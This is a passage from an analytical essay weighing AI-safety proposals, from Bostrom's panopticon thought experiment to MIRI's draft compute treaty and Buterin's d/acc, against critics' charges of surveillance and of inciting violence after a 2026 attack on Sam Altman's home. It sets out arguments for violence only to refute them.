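Verdon told Fridman that safety advocates want a global panopticon, but he did not name a source. Critics who make this accusation usually have in mind "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

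Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes rare material and large facilities, but physics might have allowed anyone to make one at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have done it. Bostrom concludes that such a world could survive only with extremely effective policing, and he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government could abuse such a system.

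Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he warns that even an unused system of "turnkey totalitarianism" would be a risk. But he also writes that protection against black balls is a reason to want better surveillance and global governance, and that this reason grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. Critics are right that a leading thinker on existential risk took the idea seriously, but they are wrong if they present it as the policy of AI safety advocates.

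The thought experiment also helps in judging that policy. Preventing dangerous AI means watching everyone if it is like the homemade bomb. But if it takes scarce equipment and large sites, as a real nuclear weapon does, inspectors can watch the equipment and leave most people alone.

### The nuclear comparison and the draft treaty

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, debated Verdon for three hours in February 2024. In MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), they discussed topics including leaded gasoline and whether anyone should publish the designs of an F-16 fighter. Leahy argued that competition always takes place within limits, which a state ultimately enforces. Verdon later shared posts that portrayed this argument as a call for violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed that portrayal as nonsense in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*.

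In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that only global dangers justify global control. If a product endangers only customers who know the risks, he would generally leave the decision to them and the company. He would have cities and countries handle harm to bystanders. He reserves treaties for products that can kill people on the other side of the planet, and he includes superintelligence among them.

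He compares the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people feared that every country would get the bomb and that someone would eventually use it. They built a coalition and an international system to prevent this, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility. That system did not require a world government. Inspectors check nuclear material and the sites that handle it without needing to search ordinary homes.

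Inspectors would have a similar opportunity with AI chips, because they could trace most new ones from a handful of companies. Verdon himself complained to Fridman that Nvidia dominates the design of the chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and that ASML supplies the machines for printing them. He sees this concentration as a weakness that someone could exploit to take control of AI.

Verdon detests the comparison. He told Manifold that nuclear weapons only destroy, whereas intelligence is useful, so the United States and China would sign a pause and secretly break it. But nuclear technology is useful too, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to civilian nuclear power. His point about the temptation to cheat is stronger, because a country that secretly kept building AI could expect enormous economic and military gains.

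A more serious weakness in the comparison is that Yudkowsky's system would have to be much stricter than the nuclear controls he takes as his model. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived so far. Yudkowsky thinks that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, so his system could not allow even one.

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, or equivalent computing power would have to register the chips and keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars and, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take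 about five years to reach the banned level.

Ordinary computer users would therefore not be monitored, and Verdon exaggerates when he says that a halt must control every ounce of compute. But he is partly right about knowledge, because the draft would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient or helps people avoid the limits. Governments would have to look into what scientists are working on to enforce that restriction.

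Each member state would apply the rules within its own borders, but the agreement would also affect countries outside it. Yudkowsky calls his proposal "an invocation of force". If North Korea built an unmonitored datacenter, he would want the great powers to demand that North Korea shut it down, and to destroy it with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. Such a system would give a few powerful states authority over all the others on this one subject, though it would fall short of a world government.

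### Buterin's middle position

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned that superintelligent AI could end humanity, and that a single group controlling it could permanently rule everyone else. In all nine Twitter polls he ran, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any one company, government or international body.

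He called his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, secure software and tools for checking information. He thinks that when defense is easy, people depend less on a powerful protector and can live more freely.

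Defense of this kind would help against engineered viruses and cyberattacks. It might not hold against an AI that is better than people at finding its gaps, and Buterin acknowledged that d/acc alone might not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested a way to slow AI down in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a permission every week. Each signature would cover every chip in the world, so no body could shut down only its enemies' chips. Dictators generally use power selectively, which this design would make hard, though officials could still abuse it by stopping every chip at once.

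### From disclosure rules to a global halt

The term "AI safety regulation" covers proposals that differ enormously in what they require governments to know.

| Proposal | Who comes under scrutiny | Surveillance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 | A few large developers | Little: published plans and incident reports |
| Reporting of very large training runs | The same developers and owners of huge datacenters | Little: reports to a government |
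| Licenses for advanced models | Developers, who need permission to proceed | Moderate: inspection of models and companies |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Owners of industrial AI chips | Little, if the hardware works as planned |
| The draft treaty | Chipmakers, owners of more than 16 leading chips, and some researchers | Extensive, but limited to AI |
| Bostrom's panopticon | Everyone | Total |

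Critics often describe proposals near the top of the table as if they were near the bottom. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "everybody needs to register their GPU". The order's reporting rule for hardware applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would have required tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale, so a hobbyist with a few GPUs had nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it did not lead to wider controls.

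Licensing is harder to defend against the charge. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Such an agency wouldn't need to spy on the public, but it could favor established companies or punish a developer whose politics officials disliked. Clear standards and the right to appeal to a court would reduce that danger but not remove it.

A global halt needs more intrusive controls than any other current proposal, and those controls might have to expand. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes a thousand times the treaty's computing limit to train today could be trained within the limit in less than seven years. Inspectors would then have to keep lowering the limit and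 monitoring owners of less and less computing power, as dangerous AI became more like Bostrom's homemade bomb, which individuals could build.

The draft proposes restricting research partly so that inspectors can keep ignoring small computers, which they can do if training methods stop improving. The restrictions would reduce scientists' freedom, but a government that doesn't restrict research will eventually have to monitor more chips.

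Verdon's remedy has a similar drawback if the danger is real. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. If the model later turned out to help people build a weapon that could kill millions, a government trying to stop them would have to monitor a very large number of users, whereas before the release it could have inspected a few datacenters.

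## The charge that belief in AI extinction leads to violence

Marc Andreessen made this charge in a June 2023 essay, almost three years before the attack on Sam Altman's home. He wrote that true believers in killer AI could not rule out a catastrophe, and so took a precautionary position that might require violence and death on a large scale. The main evidence at that time was Yudkowsky's TIME article, which was addressed to governments. After the attack in April 2026, critics could also point to a private individual who allegedly tried to kill an AI executive because he feared extinction.

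### What the critics said after the attack

On the Sunday after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He also called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers" and said such ideas had consequences. The journalist Robert Wright quotes both men in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026).

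Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, argued this at greater length in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology that donors had funded with more than $1 billion and that newspapers had spread because frightening stories attract readers. The investment writer Alexander Campbell published a similar argument that shares passages with Tan's, so the two shouldn't count as independent accounts.

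Soon after the attack, Altman himself first pointed to an "incendiary" article about him, apparently a critical profile in The New Yorker, and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted his choice of words.

Several journalists replied that AI executives had been issuing the same warnings for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argued that such warnings had always been partly a sales tactic. If talk of extinction incites violence, then Altman, Lehane's own chief executive, has contributed to it. This reply exposes a double standard, but the warnings could still be dangerous no matter who gives them.

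### From extinction to self-defense

Tan compares the suspect's reasoning to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it toward one person instead. The argument goes like this:

1. The people building advanced AI will kill everyone unless someone stops them.
2. Stopping someone who is about to kill you is self-defense, which can justify violence.
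3. So violence against the people building AI is justified.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because self-defense justifies violence only when it is necessary and has some prospect of preventing the harm. In the trolley problem, everyone knows the lever works, but an attacker would need good reason to think that hurting an executive would prevent extinction and that voting, lobbying and protest could not.

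Expected-value reasoning makes the gap easier to see. If an attack cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, far more than the one or two it might kill. If it instead raised the risk by one in a million, because it discredited the people calling for regulation, it would cause an expected 8,000 deaths in addition to those of its victims. With a 40 percent chance of the first result and a 60 percent chance of the second, the attack would cause a net 1,600 expected deaths, not counting its victims.

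This calculation doesn't use a person's p(doom), so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent will get the same answer as someone who puts it at 5 percent if they agree on how much the attack would change the risk.

These same numbers are also why critics are uneasy. Nobody can measure a change in risk as small as one in a million, or be sure of its direction. A person who already wants to act can pick a favorable figure and use 8,000 hypothetical lives to justify a murder. A firm rule against killing protects people from such reasoning.

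Some people do seem to have wrongly concluded that the risk of extinction justifies violence. Tan reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with the attack, wrote in a memoir for a college English class that he was a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. According to Techdirt, the Stop AI cofounder whose alleged threats led to the lockdown at OpenAI thought that the company was going to kill everyone and that this justified almost anything he did. Belief in AI extinction doesn't commit anyone to violence, but it can contribute to violence by people who reason badly or are unwell.

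### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky begins his reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, by admitting that every law rests on force. People who refuse to pay taxes, for example, can end up in jail. But he argues that in a well-run country this force comes from a few sources and follows rules people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying, a chance that victims of private violence don't get. He wants Altman to be subject, like everyone else, to a law against building superintelligence, and to fear no other violence, "nor fire in the night".

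One reader objected that predictable force is not the same as state force. States can be arbitrary, and Parliament fought King Charles I to defend established rules. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify violence by a lone attacker, whose targets can't know what rule they have broken or how to comply with it.

Yudkowsky also argues that attacks cannot stop AI. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, he writes, the company would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. No single researcher has the crucial knowledge, and if one died, someone else would soon solve a different part of the problem. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help the child however certain the diagnosis.

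Another reader thought this comparison missed how an attacker might think. Altman does influence how fast AI develops, so an attacker might hope to gain time by removing him. Others suggested the attacker might hope to frighten other executives or prove his sincerity. Yudkowsky concedes that stopping a small part of AI research would delay extinction slightly, and that delay could be useful if governments used it to agree on a ban. His claim that violence achieves nothing is therefore a little too strong, and his better argument is that violence harms the cause more than it helps.

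He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones. Readers questioned the statistics because successful rebels tend to hide or excuse their violence afterward, and researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works. One reader who had reviewed the literature was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Most of this research is about mass movements, which are quite different from a lone attacker with a firebomb.

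The aftermath of the attack is more direct evidence. Within two days a White House adviser was using the attack against people who had never supported violence, and PauseAI's organizers had to answer questions about a suspect during a week they had planned to spend lobbying Congress. Nothing suggests that the attack slowed AI development.

### The dispute over quotations

Yudkowsky complains that some accelerationists have invented quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters. He says that when he objects, they answer that he more or less said it.

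The complaint about "nuking" is right, since his article proposed conventional strikes. "Bombing datacenters" is closer, because an airstrike is a kind of bombing, but the phrase omits that a state would do it, and a reader could easily picture a man with a truck bomb. In either case, it is wrong to put words he didn't write in quotation marks.

Tan's essay has a similar problem. Tan correctly says that Yudkowsky called for airstrikes, but doesn't mention the international agreement they were meant to enforce. Tan also quotes his statement that "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI is that everyone dies, and then adds, "Not probably. Not maybe," even though "most likely" means "probably".

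### Whether the restraint is only strategic

A journalist once asked Yudkowsky why he didn't attack datacenters himself. According to Tan, he asked in reply whether a headline about such an attack would convince anyone that AI had been stopped and the world was safe. If not, he said, they already knew it wouldn't work. Tan and Campbell object that this restraint is strategic rather than moral. They argue that Yudkowsky didn't say violence was wrong, so he might support it if he came to think it would succeed.

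The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers the objection in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He writes that violence is ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective". In his view, people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. He thinks it unreasonable to treat someone as a supporter of violence for not saying that it is wrong.

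Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for emphasizing that violence wouldn't work. He writes that a moral argument would persuade some good people but leave others unconvinced, whereas the practical argument is an answer to everyone. This emphasis makes sense when some readers might be tempted to commit violence. He also calls such acts "bad" and wishes Altman safety, so the claim that he has no moral objection goes beyond the evidence.

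Still, whatever Yudkowsky's motives are, Tan and Campbell have found a weakness in his argument that Mowshowitz's position doesn't share. Yudkowsky writes that no terrible act would save the world, so there is no need for an upsetting conversation about acts that would. That leaves open what he would say if one could. Someone who rejects violence only because it fails may change their mind when they hear a plan that sounds workable.

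Some accelerationists have made the reverse argument, that safety advocates who reject violence can't really believe their own warnings. Mowshowitz collected examples from X, including a post that asked an advocate why she didn't bomb a datacenter. He calls this a trap because it casts advocates as dangerous if they endorse violence and insincere if they reject it. The argument relies on the same unstated premise, that violence would work. Yudkowsky suspects that some of these posters want an attack because it would help their side, though he describes them as "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

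### The suspect's ties to PauseAI

Tan calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member who held six community roles. PauseAI says he was never a member (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). By the group's account, he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, said he never had an official role.

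Both accounts may be accurate. On Discord, a "role" is a label on a user's account. It can give a moderator special powers or just show someone's country or interests, and many servers let users choose their own. His standing in the group is hard to judge from the six roles, because Tan doesn't say what they were.

More importantly, Tan also says that PauseAI deleted Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack, and that moderators had earlier deleted another user's warning about violent rhetoric on the server. If moderators did delete the warning without acting on it, that was a serious failure, whether or not the warning was about Moreno-Gama.

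On December 3, 2025, he wrote on the PauseAI server that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. At the time, this could have come from someone planning to write to Congress, though after the attack it sounds like a threat. The blog post he published the following month was darker. According to Tan, it called extinction "nearly certain" and contained a poem imagining the deaths of AI developers' children.

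Stop AI, which practices civil disobedience, says he joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. A reporter for Longview Investigations found him on a Stop AI Discord server and interviewed him in January 2026, when he already feared that extinction was near. He seems to have absorbed the movement's fears, but there is no sign that either group encouraged him to attack anyone.

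### Rhetoric that went too far

Tan also writes that the national spokesperson of the Center for AI Safety said on camera that people should go to the country's AI laboratories and "burn them down". This would be the most damaging quotation in his essay, because it concerns private people committing arson. But Tan gives no name or date. The word "should" is outside the quotation marks, so a reader can't tell whether the speaker was urging people to burn the laboratories or predicting what an angry public would do. Tan also doesn't say how the center responded, which a reader would need to know before holding it responsible. He offers no evidence that Moreno-Gama ever heard the remark.

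Some safety advocates use language that others in the movement condemn. Mowshowitz urges them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the labs brought violence on themselves. He calls a statement by Stop AI's cofounder Guido Reichstadter "quite bad" and thinks PauseAI should take the effects of its rhetoric more seriously. He still thinks people who believe superintelligence will probably kill everyone should be free to say so. He distinguishes predicting what a technology will do from condemning the people who build it. He adds that some accelerationists call anyone who delays AI a murderer, as Andreessen's manifesto comes close to doing.

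### Research on radicalization

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has argued most fully that rhetoric was to blame. After reading Moreno-Gama's Discord posts, she concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalized him over a long period. She told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can push young, anxious people toward extreme acts even when nobody calls for violence.

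Some people who work on AI safety accept part of this charge. Agustín Covarrubias, a director of the nonprofit Kairos, told The Inquirer that it would be wrong to blame the safety community, but that people can take arguments about such high stakes as justification for extreme action. He said preventing radicalization therefore had to be an active, continuing effort.

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a survey study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But fear of technology is much broader than belief in extinction by AI, and few people who express support for violence in a survey ever commit any. The association also doesn't show that the fear causes the support. People who distrust institutions, for example, may be more likely both to fear technology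 and to approve of violence.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, which he finds mainly in three movements: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. Extremists in all three see technology as a single vast machine that they must destroy completely. Most AI safety advocates don't want to destroy technology, and many like it in general. Lubrano told Goldman that it was easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the latter, and he warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

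However, his work doesn't rule out belief in extinction as a source of violence. According to *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, his framework includes an "existential" grievance, the belief that technology threatens humanity, alongside grievances over lost work and lost meaning. The article predicts that grievances about AI will spread beyond his three movements, including to people who belong to no organization. It argues that comparable grievances have turned violent when people saw real harm and thought they had no legitimate way to stop it. But the article doesn't test its theory on representative data. It also warns that treating skepticism about AI as extremism would probably make matters worse.

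Wright thinks some people who fear AI become desperate when they see rich and powerful opponents blocking regulation. His example is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who has given $50 million to Leading the Future, the political network that opposes strict AI rules. Wright holds neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky morally responsible for the firebombing, and he sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as more of a cause than Brockman's funding.

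*Fueling the fire* (2026), a survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 election, offers some indirect support for Wright's theory. Intense anger tended to go with support for undemocratic practices only among people who thought politicians didn't listen to them (Dolan, 2026, *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*). But the survey wasn't about AI, and Wright has no direct evidence that Moreno-Gama felt shut out of politics, so in this case his theory is as speculative as Weiss-Blatt's.

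Others blame the industry's confidence. Experts cited in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, argued that people can become desperate when they hear that AI will disrupt their lives and that nothing can stop it. These explanations could all be true. Warnings of extinction might frighten people, talk of inevitability might make lawful action look pointless, and a famous chief executive is an obvious target.

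### What a few cases can show

If prosecutors prove their account, the Moreno-Gama case shows that a person who believes in extinction by AI can turn to violence. It can't show how often this happens, or whether Moreno-Gama would have become violent without that belief. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how far he was drawn to the group because he was already troubled. Even if illness made him violent, his fears about AI may have determined whom he attacked.

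To show that belief in AI extinction increases violence, researchers would have to compare people who hold it with otherwise similar people who don't. Critics usually start with an attacker and examine what he read, which leaves out everyone who read the same books and did not become violent.

They also tend to group together cases with different causes. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a datacenter. Gibson's young son was inside. A note left there read "No Data Centers" and did not mention extinction. Police had not announced a suspect or a motive when The Inquirer reported on the case, yet Tan presents it as a product of the same ideology. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over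 AI policy or datacenters. People who live near datacenters mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. Mowshowitz predicts that over the next several years, most violence connected with worries about AI will have nothing to do with existential risk.
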